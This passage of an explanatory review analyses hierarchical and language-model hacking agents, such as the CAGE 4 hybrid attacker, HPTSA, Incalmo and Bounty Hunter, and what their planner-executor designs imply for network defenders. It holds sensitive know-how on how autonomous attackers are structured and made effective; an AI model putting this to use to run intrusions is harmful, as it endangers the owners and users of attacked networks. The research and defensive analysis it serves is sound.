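# Hierarchical planning in adversarial agents and what it implies for defender design

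## What is a layered attacker, and what would it mean for a defence to match it?

A layered attacker is an attacking agent, usually software, that makes decisions at two levels. The upper level, or planner, chooses a strategy or an intermediate goal, such as taking control of a particular server. The lower level, or executor, chooses the specific actions to carry it out, such as scanning one machine or logging in to another. A single-level agent instead has one decision rule, which takes in whatever the agent observes and returns the next action.

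Researchers build layered attackers with reinforcement learning in simulated networks and with language models that probe software and chatbots. Security teams reported AI-run intrusions in 2025 and 2026. An attacker with a planner has a final goal, a current strategy and a next step. A defender that reacts to each step as it arrives might miss the strategy behind it, but it might still do well if blocking steps is enough to stop the plan.

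### Agents, policies and what they can observe

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. An agent acts in an environment over a series of time steps. At each step, the environment is in some state s, and the agent chooses an action a and receives a numerical reward r. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, in which the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process, or MDP.

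Neither the attacker nor the defender of a computer network can see its whole state. The attacker does not know what lies behind the machines it has reached, and the defender works from alerts, some of them false. This is usually modelled as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives an observation o that depends on the hidden state but does not reveal it. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026) model a network defender this way in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*. Their hidden state covers the layout of the network, which machines the attacker holds, how far the attack has progressed and what the defender has changed. Because a single alert gives little information about this state and a series gives more, they also give the defender a record of past alerts that fades over time. The defender also cannot directly observe the attacker's goal.

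### Planner, executor and options

Doppalapudi and colleagues write their two-level scheme for a defender, but the notation fits an attacker equally well:

- The planner acts once every k steps. It picks a goal g with probability π_high(g | o), where o is often a coarse summary of what the agent can observe.
- The executor acts at every step. It picks an action a with probability π_low(a | o, g), so the same observation can lead to different actions under different goals.

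The goal stays fixed until the planner's next turn. In their defender, g is the subnet (a section of the network) that needs attention and k is 5, so in a 100-step episode the planner decides 20 times and the executor 100 times. For an attacker, g might be "control the file server", and the actions would be the scans and logins it uses to achieve that.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) had earlier defined a more general version of this idea, the option, in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a course of action with three parts: a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping. Their example is opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob and turning it, and it ends when the door is open. A goal held for exactly k steps is an option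 that stops on a timer, and a single action is an option that lasts one step. They showed that an MDP with a fixed set of options is a semi-Markov decision process, a well-understood kind of decision problem in which the time each choice takes can vary. Standard planning methods therefore work on options much as they do on actions.

Holding a goal for several steps leaves a planner with fewer choices to make. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone controller that acts every 0.03 seconds, making 1,000 decisions in a 30-second flight. A planner that held each goal for 50 of those steps would make 20. The number of possible plans falls much further than the number of decisions. Choosing among ten actions at each of 20 steps allows 10²⁰ sequences, whereas choosing among four goals every five steps allows 4⁴, or 256. The executor still has to know how to reach each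 goal, but it can learn that once and use it in many plans.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a program had to calculate each cell's value, meaning how good a position it was for reaching a target. When the program planned with single moves, each round of calculation spread accurate values outward by one cell, and after two rounds most cells still had none. With options of the form "go to that hallway", two rounds covered the whole grid and produced the best policy. They acknowledged that the case was favourable, because they had supplied the options by hand and the target was itself a hallway. When they moved the target to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never reach it, so the program needed single moves as well.

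A hierarchy helps when its goals suit the task, but it gives an agent no abilities that a single-level agent could not have in principle. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), notes that single actions can always express the best policy for an MDP, and that a hierarchy usually speeds up learning but somewhat lowers final performance. It adds that a single neural network can carry a hierarchy implicitly, without a separate planner. An attacker's behaviour may therefore look planned to a defender even if nobody built a planner into it.

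Committing to a subtask can also slow an agent down. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives a small grid example in which chance events can make an unfinished subtask the wrong one to pursue. An agent that finished every subtask before choosing again needed 12 steps on average. The same agent needed 11 when it could choose again at every step, and 8 after it was trained to work that way. An attacker that holds its goals for a long time may be similarly slow to react when a defender changes the network, and a layered defender runs the same risk.

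### Attack stages, tactics and techniques

Security analysts divided intrusions into stages long before anyone automated them. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) listed seven: reconnaissance, weaponization (preparing the malicious file), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Simulations tend to use a shorter list, roughly reconnaissance, entry, gaining privileges, moving between machines, and impact. Hutchins and colleagues argued that since an attacker has to get through every stage, "just one mitigation breaks the chain". This is true of a single attempt, but in their own example the attacker returns three months later with a new means of delivery that gets round the earlier block. They therefore wanted defences at several stages at once.

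The other common vocabulary is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that the research organisation MITRE compiles mainly from public incident reports. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, obtaining credentials is a tactic, and extracting them from a machine's memory is one technique for doing so. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for business networks. Unlike the Lockheed Martin stages, the tactics have no set order, and an intrusion may skip some.

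Tactics and techniques correspond only loosely to the planner's goal g and the executor's choice. Analysts assign these labels from outside and can apply them just as easily to a single-level agent, so a neat sequence of tactics in a log doesn't prove that the attacker has a planner. A tactic is also not a final goal, since an attacker who wants to steal data and one who wants to shut down a factory both need higher privileges on the way. MITRE also revises the categories, and in April 2026 it split one long-standing tactic, defence evasion, into stealth and defence impairment.

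### The simulated networks

Most of the evidence on learned defenders comes from simulators, because nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working network. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they know of no defender in production whose responses come from reinforcement learning. In the simulators, the attacker is called the red agent and the defender the blue agent. Two simulation platforms matter most.

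CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is the basis of the CAGE challenges, public contests from a defence research partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The first two challenges were for a single blue agent and the next two were for teams (*CybORG++*, 2024).

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules of CAGE 2. The network supports a factory and has three subnets. The red agent starts with full control of one user's machine and tries to reach and disrupt an operational server. At each step, the blue agent picks one of 145 actions, which let it monitor the network, analyse a machine, set up decoys, remove an intruder, or restore a machine to a clean state. It loses 0.1 points per step for each additional user machine the red agent fully controls, and 1 point per step for each server.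 It also loses 1 point whenever it restores a machine and 10 whenever the red agent disrupts the operational server. Episodes last 30, 50 or 100 steps. The two active red agents follow written rules. B-line knows the network and heads straight for the operational server, while Meander explores subnet by subnet.

CAGE 4 is larger. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, Rathbun and colleagues, 2024) describes seven security zones, each with 4 to 16 machines, and five blue agents that share a reward but observe only their own zones. An eighth zone has no defences, so the attacker always keeps a foothold. Alerts are unreliable and vanish once reported, and actions take one to five steps. The red agents can scan quickly, with a 75% chance of raising an alert, or slowly, with a 25% chance. The blue team loses points when it restores machines, when users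 cannot reach services and when the attacker disrupts critical systems.

An episode lasts 500 steps. The standard red agent is again a script that looks up how much access it has to a machine and draws its next action from fixed probabilities. Rice and colleagues changed those probabilities, and the way the script picks its next machine, to make it push harder towards disruption. One leading defender's average score fell from about −187 to −1,116. A CAGE score therefore measures performance against a particular attacker, and the standard attackers have no learned planner.

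Cyberwheel comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. According to *The MAL Simulator* (2026), a comparison of such platforms, its developers wanted to fix shortcomings of the CAGE environments, among them limited configurability. Cyberwheel represents a network as machines, subnets and routers. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) explains that researchers can use settings files to specify the network layout and both agents' actions, observations and rewards. Doppalapudi and colleagues ran it with 15, 100 and 1,010 machines. Their blue agent could place a decoy, isolate a machine or do nothing. Their red agent was a script based on ATT&CK techniques that followed six steps in order, from an initial scan to disrupting a server, and each success took between 1 and 50 points from the defender.

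### Three readings of "matching"

The claim that a defence should match a layered attacker can mean at least three things.

One way for a defence to match a layered attacker is **layered control**, in which the defender has its own planner and executor. Singh and colleagues built a defender in which a master policy chooses between jobs such as investigating and recovering machines, and a separate policy for each job picks the action. They did this because a single defending agent could have up to 242 actions to choose from. The master policy does not need to infer the attacker's goal, and it would be just as useful against an attacker with no planner.

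Another is **plan recognition**, which means inferring the attacker's goal and plan from its actions so far. A defender can do this and still respond with a single-level policy that takes the estimated goal as an extra input.

The last is **equal foresight**, meaning the defender looks as far ahead as the attacker does. The CAGE 2 rules show why this is a separate matter. Restoring a user's machine loses the defender 1 point and saves 0.1 per step, so counting only those points, it produces a net gain only after ten steps. A defender that looks five steps ahead will leave the intruder in place, even if it knows the intruder's goal. The discount factor can also limit foresight. A loss fifty steps away counts for about 0.5% of its size when γ is 0.9 and about 60% when γ is 0.99.

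Real systems often mix these. Kiely and colleagues describe CAGE 2 defenders in which a selector identifies which scripted red agent is attacking and hands control to a policy trained against that agent. If such a defender scores well, the cause could be the layers, the recognition or just the specialised training. The evidence for each reading therefore has to be judged separately. Comparing layered and single-level defenders gives evidence about layered control, but it doesn't show whether inferring intent is worthwhile.

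### A running example

A small invented case helps to keep the readings apart. An attacker is on the far side of a gateway, the one connection into a company's network. It wants either to steal a database or to disrupt a server, and before the defender has observed anything the two goals are equally likely. The defender can protect the database, protect the server, or cut the gateway, which stops the attacker whatever it wants but also shuts out legitimate users. The costs to the defender are these:

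| Defender's response | Attacker wants the database | Attacker wants the server |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the database | 0 | 10 |
| Protect the server | 10 | 0 |
| Cut the gateway | 3 | 3 |

A defender with layered control would take "protect the database" as a goal and leave the individual steps to its executor. With plan recognition, it would start with even odds on which of the two kinds of attacker it faces and update them from the attacker's early actions. The more differently the two kinds behave at the start, the more the odds would shift. If the defender can wait, it also needs foresight, because another observation may be worth having only while the attacker is still outside the gateway.

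## How do attackers trained in simulated networks divide strategy from action?

An attacker that learns by trial and error must stumble on a successful intrusion before it can learn to repeat one. This rarely happens by chance in a simulated network, because the attacker has many actions to choose from and most of the reward comes only after a long run of correct ones. Researchers have tried to make the search easier by dividing the attacker into parts. In 2026, an attacker with a language model as planner and a trained neural network as executor broke into at least one machine in every test episode against a leading CAGE 4 defender, though the planner may have contributed less to this result than it appears.

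### Too many actions and a late reward

*Deep hierarchical reinforcement agents for automated penetration testing* (Tran, Akella and colleagues, 2021) calculates how quickly the number of possible attacker actions grows in the CybORG simulator. Penetration testing is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. Some of the attacker's actions run from one host (a machine on the network) to another, some from a host to a subnet, and some stay on a single host. With p hosts, q subnets, and m, n and o types of action in these three categories respectively, the total can reach m·p·(p − 1) + n·p·q + o·p. The first term grows with the square of the number of hosts. In the paper's scenarios, the attacker had 49 actions with 6 hosts, 550 with 24 hosts, and 4,646 with 100 hosts.

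Their single-level baseline was a deep Q-network, or DQN. This is a neural network that estimates Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Training pushes the estimates towards the rule

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. If thousands of actions have nearly the same value, small errors decide which one comes out on top, and the maximum carries those errors back into the estimates for earlier steps.

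The late reward makes this worse. The simulator hid a flag on one or more hosts, and the attacker did not know which. Capturing the flag earned most of the roughly 20 points available, with a small bonus for each host taken on the way. If an attack needs five decisions and only one action is right each time, about one random attempt in 2 × 10¹⁸ would succeed with 4,646 actions, compared with one in 100,000 with ten. The real odds are better, since several routes may work and a wrong action seldom ends the attempt, but the difference shows why researchers want the attacker to choose among fewer actions. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a 2024 comparison of three learning methods, describes the same pattern in earlier work, where agents found attack paths in small networks but most became unstable as the number of actions and states grew.

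### Splitting the list of actions

Tran and colleagues numbered every action and had several small DQNs each choose part of the number. For 1,000 actions, three agents choose one digit each, so 7, 4 and 2 together mean action 742. In general, the program multiplies the number built so far by the count of options at the next level and adds the next agent's choice. Four agents with about ten options each were enough for the 100-host network.

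Dividing strategy from action worked much better than using a single DQN. On networks of 60 and 70 hosts, the single agent learned the best policy in only one run out of four. At 100 hosts it made no progress, while the divided agent began to settle on the best policy after about 4,000 episodes.

Because all the small agents learn from one shared reward, each can get credit or blame for what another did. *Cascaded Reinforcement Learning Agents for Large Action Spaces in Autonomous Penetration Testing* (Tran, Standen and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains them together through a mixing network, which combines their separate Q-values into one total. The total never falls when one agent's value rises, so choosing each agent's highest-valued option also gives the highest total. On the 60-host network, this made results slightly more consistent between runs but required extra tuning.

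Neither version has a planner in the sense used here. The numbering is arbitrary, so the first digit does not stand for a goal such as "reach the file server". Every agent chooses again at each step, without seeing the others' choices. Both papers leave subgoals to future work. They show that dividing a choice makes it easier to learn, and an attacker can benefit from that without having a strategy for a defender to infer.

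### A language model that plans and a controller that acts

Shaikh, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness*, built an attacker that uses separate models for planning and execution. The planner is a language model whose parameters stay frozen. Every 20 steps, or sooner if an action fails, it reads a network summary of up to 600 tokens (word fragments) and produces an intent, which specifies a type of action, an ATT&CK tactic, a target and how much risk to take. The executor, which they call a controller, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It works from both the intent and its own view of the network, a list of 445 numbers.

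The controller has only ten actions. Four gather information, one exploits a service to get into a host, one raises the attacker's privileges there, two disrupt services, one withdraws from a host and one waits. The list can be this short because the program, rather than the controller, chooses the host, based on the intent and what the attacker knows so far. A controller that also had to pick among 100 known hosts would have several hundred options. A filter also removes any action that has no valid target at that moment.

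Strategy and action are divided less cleanly than the names suggest. When an intent specifies both the type of action and the target, the controller decides little more than when to act and whether to follow it. Such an intent is closer to an instruction for the next few moves than to a strategy for the whole intrusion.

In CAGE 4, taking one host from discovery to disruption needs at least ten steps, or twelve with the quieter scan, and the defender can wipe out that progress by restoring the host. To give the controller something to learn from before it completes the whole chain, Shaikh and colleagues added three layers of reward to the one that comes from the environment:

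| Layer | What it rewards or penalises | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The defender's losses | The defender's score with the sign reversed |
| Milestones | Finding a host; scanning it | +0.2; +0.5 |
| | Getting into a host; gaining full control; disrupting it | +5; +3; +5 |
| | Finding a new subnet; first break-in in a defended subnet | +1; +8 |
| Constraints | Exploiting before scanning, or raising privileges before getting in | −0.05 |
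| | Trying to disrupt a host without full control | −0.1 |
| Agreement | Following the planner's intent; departing from it | +1; −0.3 |

A complete attack on one host is worth 13.7 milestone points, plus 8 if it is the first break-in in a defended subnet. If the agreement bonus applies at every step, as the reward formula implies, a controller that follows an intent for 20 steps earns another 20 points. The planner therefore gives the controller information during an attack and, in training, also gives it a frequent reward for following the language model's suggestions.

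Training lasted at least 20,000 episodes, with a limit of 48 hours. It used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In some versions, the language model also wrote a short reflection after each episode and read its recent reflections before the next, a technique called Reflexion.

### One hundred per cent, thirty per cent and zero

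The opponent was H-MARL Expert, a version of the layered defender from Singh and colleagues with a fixed rule as its master policy. Shaikh and colleagues ran each attacker for 200 episodes and counted those in which it broke into at least one host through its own exploits. They also counted attempts to exploit a host, raise privileges or disrupt a service, shown here as averages per episode:

| Attacker | Episodes with a break-in | Attack attempts per episode |
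|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B as planner, trained controller | 100% | 17.8 |
| The same, with reflections | 99.5% | 2.7 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B as planner, trained controller | 94% | 11.6 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 30% | 1.3 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B alone | 6.5% | 108.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 1% | 5.5 |
| Trained controller alone | 0% | Few |

The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Qwen3 is a general-purpose family, QwQ was built for long chains of reasoning, and Foundation-Sec was trained on security material. QwQ-32B was the best of 14 language models that chose every action themselves, and eight of the 14 never broke into anything.

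The most informative comparison is between the same language model with and without a controller. Qwen3-1.7B went from 1% alone to 100% with a controller, and Foundation-Sec-8B went from 6.5% to 94%. Foundation-Sec alone evidently attacked often enough, making over 100 attempts per episode, but nearly all of them were useless. The small models lacked a way to turn a sensible aim into an action that worked in this particular simulator, which the controller had learned over thousands of practice episodes.

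The planner is harder to credit with much strategy. A 1.7-billion-parameter model outperformed a security model almost five times its size, which Shaikh and colleagues attribute mainly to more reliable output and fewer planning failures. If producing a well-formed intent matters more than drawing on security knowledge, the planner's job in this task can't have been very demanding.

### How much is one break-in worth?

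Counting a single break-in as success sets a low standard, and the attacker's starting position lowers it further. *CAGE Challenge 4*, the rules from contest organiser TTCP, places the attacker on a random machine in the undefended contractor network. The definition of success excludes that machine but not its neighbours, so an attacker could succeed by exploiting another unprotected machine beside it.

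The number of hosts that the attackers found suggests that many of them stayed in the contractor network. A zone holds 10 hosts on average if every size is equally likely, and the best hybrid found an average of 10.01 per episode. Several language models that almost never broke in found about as many. CAGE Challenge's *Red Overview* explains that the basic discovery action covers only the attacker's own subnet. To learn of hosts elsewhere, an attacker has to take full control of one particular server in its zone or wait for a careless user to let it in somewhere new. Still, an average of ten doesn't prove that the attackers never left the contractor network.

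The number of attack attempts also implies that many successes were break-ins that went no further. With reflections, the Qwen3 hybrid succeeded in 199 of 200 episodes but averaged only 2.7 attempts per episode, and a complete attack on one host takes three: an exploit, a gain in privileges and a disruption. Shaikh and colleagues write that the hybrids did reach the later stages, but the headline results don't include a separate rate for those stages. The reward scheme gave 8 extra points for the first break-in in a defended subnet, and a success rate based on that event would have been a much harder test of the defender.

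A scripted attacker would also have been a useful baseline. When Singh and colleagues tested H-MARL Expert against the standard CAGE 4 script, an average of 19% of hosts had an intruder, and the script disrupted the critical service 0.88 times per episode. Those figures include intruders who arrived through phishing, so they don't directly measure break-ins by exploit. Still, a script with no learning or planner would probably meet the same success criterion in most episodes.

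### What the comparison leaves confounded

The 0% for learning alone comes from an agent that hardly attacked, because its policy collapsed into scanning for other machines at almost every step. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the reward for the hybrid and, to keep the comparison controlled, did not tune it for the controller alone. They add that the result does not represent the best that reinforcement learning could do, yet they conclude that standalone approaches are "fundamentally insufficient". Removing the planner also removed the agreement bonus and the suggested targets, so the experiment can't separate the value of planning from that of a more generous reward and a narrower choice of targets.

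A fairer test would keep the frequent reward and the target selection but replace the language model with a fixed checklist: scan, exploit, raise privileges, disrupt. If that attacker did as well as the hybrid, the benefit would come from the structure of the task rather than the language model's planning.

The 30% for language models alone has different problems. All 14 models had open weights and at most 70 billion parameters, and they were far behind the strongest systems of 2026. They also had no practice in CAGE 4, while the controller had at least 20,000 episodes, so the difference between 30% and 100% reflects both layering and training. The Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more explored the network well but never attempted an exploit, so their results don't show how well they would plan a break-in.

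The defender, H-MARL Expert, stayed fixed throughout the hybrid's training, so the hybrid could learn to exploit any regular pattern in the defence. The defender had trained only against scripted attackers, and Singh and colleagues left attackers that adapt to future work. Training against a fixed defender is a fair way to look for weaknesses, but it doesn't show much about how the contest would go if the defender could retrain too. *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes an extension of CAGE 4 that would allow this test, because both the red and the blue team can learn. An attacker can also adapt to a fixed defender without this kind of planner. *Trident* (2026), for example, generates its attack policies as computer code and runs them against trained defenders in CAGE 4 and Cyberwheel.

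### When the plan makes no difference

Five months later, members of the same group published *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which removes some of these confounds. It compared attackers in which both levels learned by reinforcement with attackers in which both levels were language models. The planner again set a compact intent, this time a tactic, a target zone and a level of risk. Six versions each ran for 200 episodes in CAGE 4 and in each of two Cyberwheel networks, 3,600 episodes in all. The defenders were again fixed, with H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4 and trained layered defenders in Cyberwheel.

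They also adopted a stricter measure of success, counting an episode only if the attacker disrupted at least one host. Compromise alone couldn't rank the attackers, because all 18 combinations of attacker and network achieved it in 100% of episodes, including those with DeepHat, a security model that never disrupted anything. In the earlier study, DeepHat working alone had achieved a compromise only 4% of the time. The two studies set up their agents differently, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra layer caused the increase.

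On disruption they differed widely:

| Network | Best attacker with two learned levels | Best attacker with two language-model levels |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE 4 | 78.5% | 18.0% |
| Cyberwheel, 100 hosts | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Cyberwheel, 1,010 hosts | 0% | 55.0% |

The attacker in the 78.5% result had no language model, and its reward in CAGE 4 was whatever the defender lost, with no bonuses for scanning or breaking in. Reinforcement learning can evidently learn to disrupt this network against this defender, so the earlier 0% result was due in large part to how that experiment was set up. However, this attacker differed from the earlier one in several respects, including its ability to run up to six operators in different zones.

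The attackers failed at different stages. In CAGE 4, an attacker built from two gpt-oss models (open models from OpenAI, with 120 billion parameters for the planner and 20 billion for the executor) gained full control of a host in every episode but disrupted one in only 2%. In the largest Cyberwheel network, the learned attackers found between 21 and 50 hosts per episode but gained full control of one in at most 3.5% of episodes. Foundation-Sec did so in 91% of episodes on the same network, so the network itself was not the obstacle. The reward may partly explain the learned attackers' failure. They earned 5 points for discovering a host and 20 for raising privileges, and the network had 1,010 hosts to discover. If so, this is a milder form of the endless scanning in the earlier study, and adding a planner trained on similar rewards did not stop it.

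To test whether the learned planner mattered, Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues then scrambled its subgoals in CAGE 4. The executor took each action exactly as many times as before. It had learned to ignore the planner, so the two-level attacker was behaving like a single-level agent. Success had been higher when the planner learned when to act (78.5%) than when it acted every ten steps (68.5%). Since the plans had no effect, the researchers attribute that gap to differences between the executors, which they had trained separately for each schedule.

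They ran this test only on the learned attacker in CAGE 4, whose executor did the same things whatever subgoal the planner set. A defender who inferred that subgoal perfectly would have gained nothing. The earlier hybrid might well give a different result, because its intent also selects the target host, and scrambling it would presumably send the attacker to the wrong machines. A defender who could infer the hybrid's intent might learn which host it would target next.

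## Do language-model hacking agents need an explicit planner?

Language models from 2024 and early 2025 were poor hackers when they worked alone. They lost track of what they had found and got stuck in dead ends, so researchers gave them separate planners, ready-made tasks or conventional planning algorithms, which often improved their results greatly. By December 2026, OpenAI's strongest public model could take over the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute had built, in every attempt and without human help. A planner may still save such a model time and money, but it no longer seems that every capable attacker needs one.

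### Lost context and dead ends

The simplest hacking agent is one language model in a loop. It issues a command, reads the output and issues the next. Everything it reads goes into its context, the text the model can take into account at once, and hacking tools produce a lot of text.

In *VulnBot*, Kong, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran two open-weight Llama models on practice hacking tasks and sorted 203 failures by cause. The most common cause, at 42%, was what they call loss of session context. It accounted for about 40% of failures at the exploitation stage, where the models often forgot machines they had already scanned. It also accounted for 65% of reconnaissance failures, but the category is broad. Their example from that stage is a model that did not carry out the scan its user had described, which sounds more like misreading an instruction than forgetting. When the models were scanning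 for weaknesses, most failures came from failed tools and wrong command settings.

A model's context can cause problems long before it is full. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Incalmo*, describe an attack in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens, well below its limit. One command returned over 30,000 characters of file paths. They think this clutter makes it harder for a model to keep to a high-level plan. Depending on the model and the network, between 47% and 90% of the tasks that their best single agent attempted were irrelevant to the attack.

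Single agents are also bad at switching approaches. After a long attempt to exploit one type of weakness, an agent has to try another while its context is still full of the failed attempt. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) write in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that agents often get confused at this point.

Kong and colleagues split the work into reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation. A planner keeps a graph of which tasks depend on which, and a summariser passes only the main findings from one stage to the next. With this scaffold (the code, tools and memory around a model that let it act over many steps), Llama 3.1-405B completed ten of 33 tasks (30%), compared with three (9%) without it. GPT-4o completed seven without the scaffold, so even then changing the model could add four tasks, over half of the seven that the scaffold added.

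### A planner, a manager and six specialists

HPTSA, which stands for hierarchical planning and task-specific agents, has three levels. Zhu and colleagues first released it in 2024 and tested it mainly with GPT-4. It attacks websites as follows:

1. The planner explores the site and decides which types of weakness to look for and on which pages.
2. The team manager chooses a specialist, gives it instructions and reads the result. It can then send the same specialist back with more detail or call another.
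3. The specialist attempts the attack. Four of the six specialists each cover one class of web vulnerability, one operates a scanning tool, and one is a generalist. They have their own tools, instructions and reference documents.

When a specialist reaches a dead end, its run ends and the manager starts another, so the specialist never has to backtrack. In one case, the first specialist succeeded on its third run. The second specialist failed three times, but its attempts showed which part of the site was worth attention. The manager gave that narrower target to another specialist, which exploited a second vulnerability on its first run.

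Zhu and colleagues tested HPTSA on 14 real vulnerabilities in open-source web software, all published after GPT-4's training data ended, without describing them to the agents. HPTSA exploited 18% on a single try and 42% within five tries, which were 4.3 times and twice the rates of a single GPT-4 agent from the group's earlier work. Two standard vulnerability scanners and MetaGPT, a general-purpose team of agents, exploited none. When told what the vulnerability was, the single agent reached about 1.8 times HPTSA's five-try rate, so finding the vulnerability was evidently a large part of the difficulty, and HPTSA only partly overcame it. In one failure, the attack depended on an address that appeared nowhere on the website, so choosing a different specialist would not have helped.

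These percentages come from small numbers of successful runs. If each vulnerability was attempted five times, they correspond to about 13 successes in 70 runs for HPTSA and three for the single agent.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the system without the hierarchy, calling specialists at random. Single-try success fell 13-fold, which would be about one success in 70. This shows that something has to choose sensibly among the specialists, but random choice is too weak an alternative to show that the chooser must be a separate agent. Removing the reference documents more than halved single-try success, so HPTSA's advantage did not come from planning alone.

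Replacing GPT-4 with a stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, did not improve the results. With o3, HPTSA succeeded on 36% of the vulnerabilities within five tries, probably one vulnerability fewer than with GPT-4. The reference documents had helped GPT-4, but they misled o3, which in 30% of its attempts copied commands without adapting them to the site. Since o3 ran only inside the scaffold, the test does not show whether it would have done better alone.

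### Giving the model fewer, larger tasks

In Incalmo, the language model does the planning but little of the execution. The model chooses among five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain privileges, search a machine for information, and copy data out. It writes its choices as short programs, so one instruction can cover every machine on a list. Conventional software then works out the commands.

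Separate software stores findings from the attack and calculates possible routes to a target. The model can query these findings and routes as needed, which keeps most of the raw output out of its context.

Singer and colleagues tested Incalmo on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, allowing five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each. With Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo captured a critical machine or data file at least once in five attempts on 37 networks. When the same model issued its own commands, it did this on three. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks and captured every critical asset on nine.

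They then used ten of the networks to test what caused the improvement. When they replaced the five large tasks with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file, but kept the stored findings and the route calculations, none of ten language models succeeded on any network. When they instead kept the large tasks but denied the models direct access to the findings and routes, each model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. The size of the tasks therefore mattered more than direct access to the findings and routes.

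The gains disappeared when a language model took over execution again. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 both planned the attack and executed all five tasks, the attack failed on all three networks in that test. When the model executed only one task, the attack could still succeed, depending on the task. In the hybrid attackers in CAGE 4, a small language model likewise became effective only after a trained controller took over its actions.

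Incalmo is therefore better evidence that hacking agents need a reliable executor than that they need a separate planner. The software also did some of the planning by calculating the routes. Incalmo's failures, however, came from the language model's planning. Three networks required one scan from outside and another from inside, and the model did not seem to account for the possibility that scanning from a new position could reveal different machines.

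Anthropic, which had a researcher on the project, noted in 2025 that the team had built some of Incalmo's tools with the simulated networks in mind and would have to add others to threaten real networks. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

### Planning from preconditions and effects

Classical planning is much older than language models. It describes each action by its preconditions, the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and its effects, the facts that hold afterwards. A planner can then work out that an agent must know a folder's location before copying it, and that the agent can find the location by searching the disk.

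Bounty Hunter (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2025) plans attacks in this way without a language model. It extends Caldera, an open-source tool that imitates attackers and has a library of over 1,700 actions. The user names a goal, and the program keeps a set of known facts, K. It can take an action only if K contains all the action's preconditions, and afterwards it adds the action's effects to K. One action follows another if it needs a fact that the earlier one supplies.

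To choose between the available actions, Bounty Hunter gives each a score that includes what it could lead to:

f(a) = r(a) + g · max f(a′)

Here r(a) is the action's own reward, g is a discount factor, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ that can follow a. The rule has the same form as the one for Q-values in reinforcement learning, but the program calculates the scores from written preconditions and needs no training.

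Suppose the goal is to copy out a sensitive folder. By default, the goal is worth 1,000, every other action is worth 1, and the discount factor g is 0.4. Compressing the folder is one step before the goal, so it scores 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401. Finding the folder is two steps before, so it scores 1 + 0.4 × 401, or about 161. At the start, only finding the folder has its preconditions met, so it goes first. Eight steps before the goal, the 1,000 points add less than 1 to an action's score, so a long attack might need a larger goal reward or a higher g.

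In a demonstration, Bounty Hunter took over a small Windows network of two workstations and the server that manages their accounts. It started with only a range of network addresses. Its first method of finding an administrator's password failed, so it chose the action with the next-highest score, first obtaining the higher privileges that action needed. Separate rules outside the scoring handled the initial break-in and the gain in privileges. The network had deliberately weak settings, with antivirus software switched off, and Bounty Hunter's library already contained every action the attack needed.

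Bounty Hunter plans, but it isn't layered in the sense used here. The user sets the final goal, a single scoring rule picks every action, and no upper level chooses intermediate goals. An attacker can therefore look several steps ahead without a separate planner and executor.

The main limitation of an explicit planner is that someone has to write the actions and their preconditions in advance. The planner also needs to know what an action will achieve, and an attacker does not know what a scan will find. CheckMate, the system described in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), deals with this by combining a planner with a language model. It leaves the effects of some actions blank until they have run. The language model then reads the output and turns it into facts that the planner can use.

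In each round of a loop, the classical planner lists the actions that are currently possible, a language model picks one, and a language-model agent carries it out from a template that fixes the tool and most of the command. The planner therefore keeps the attack from overlooking options or repeating itself, but the language model still decides which option looks most promising.

### Have stronger models absorbed the planner?

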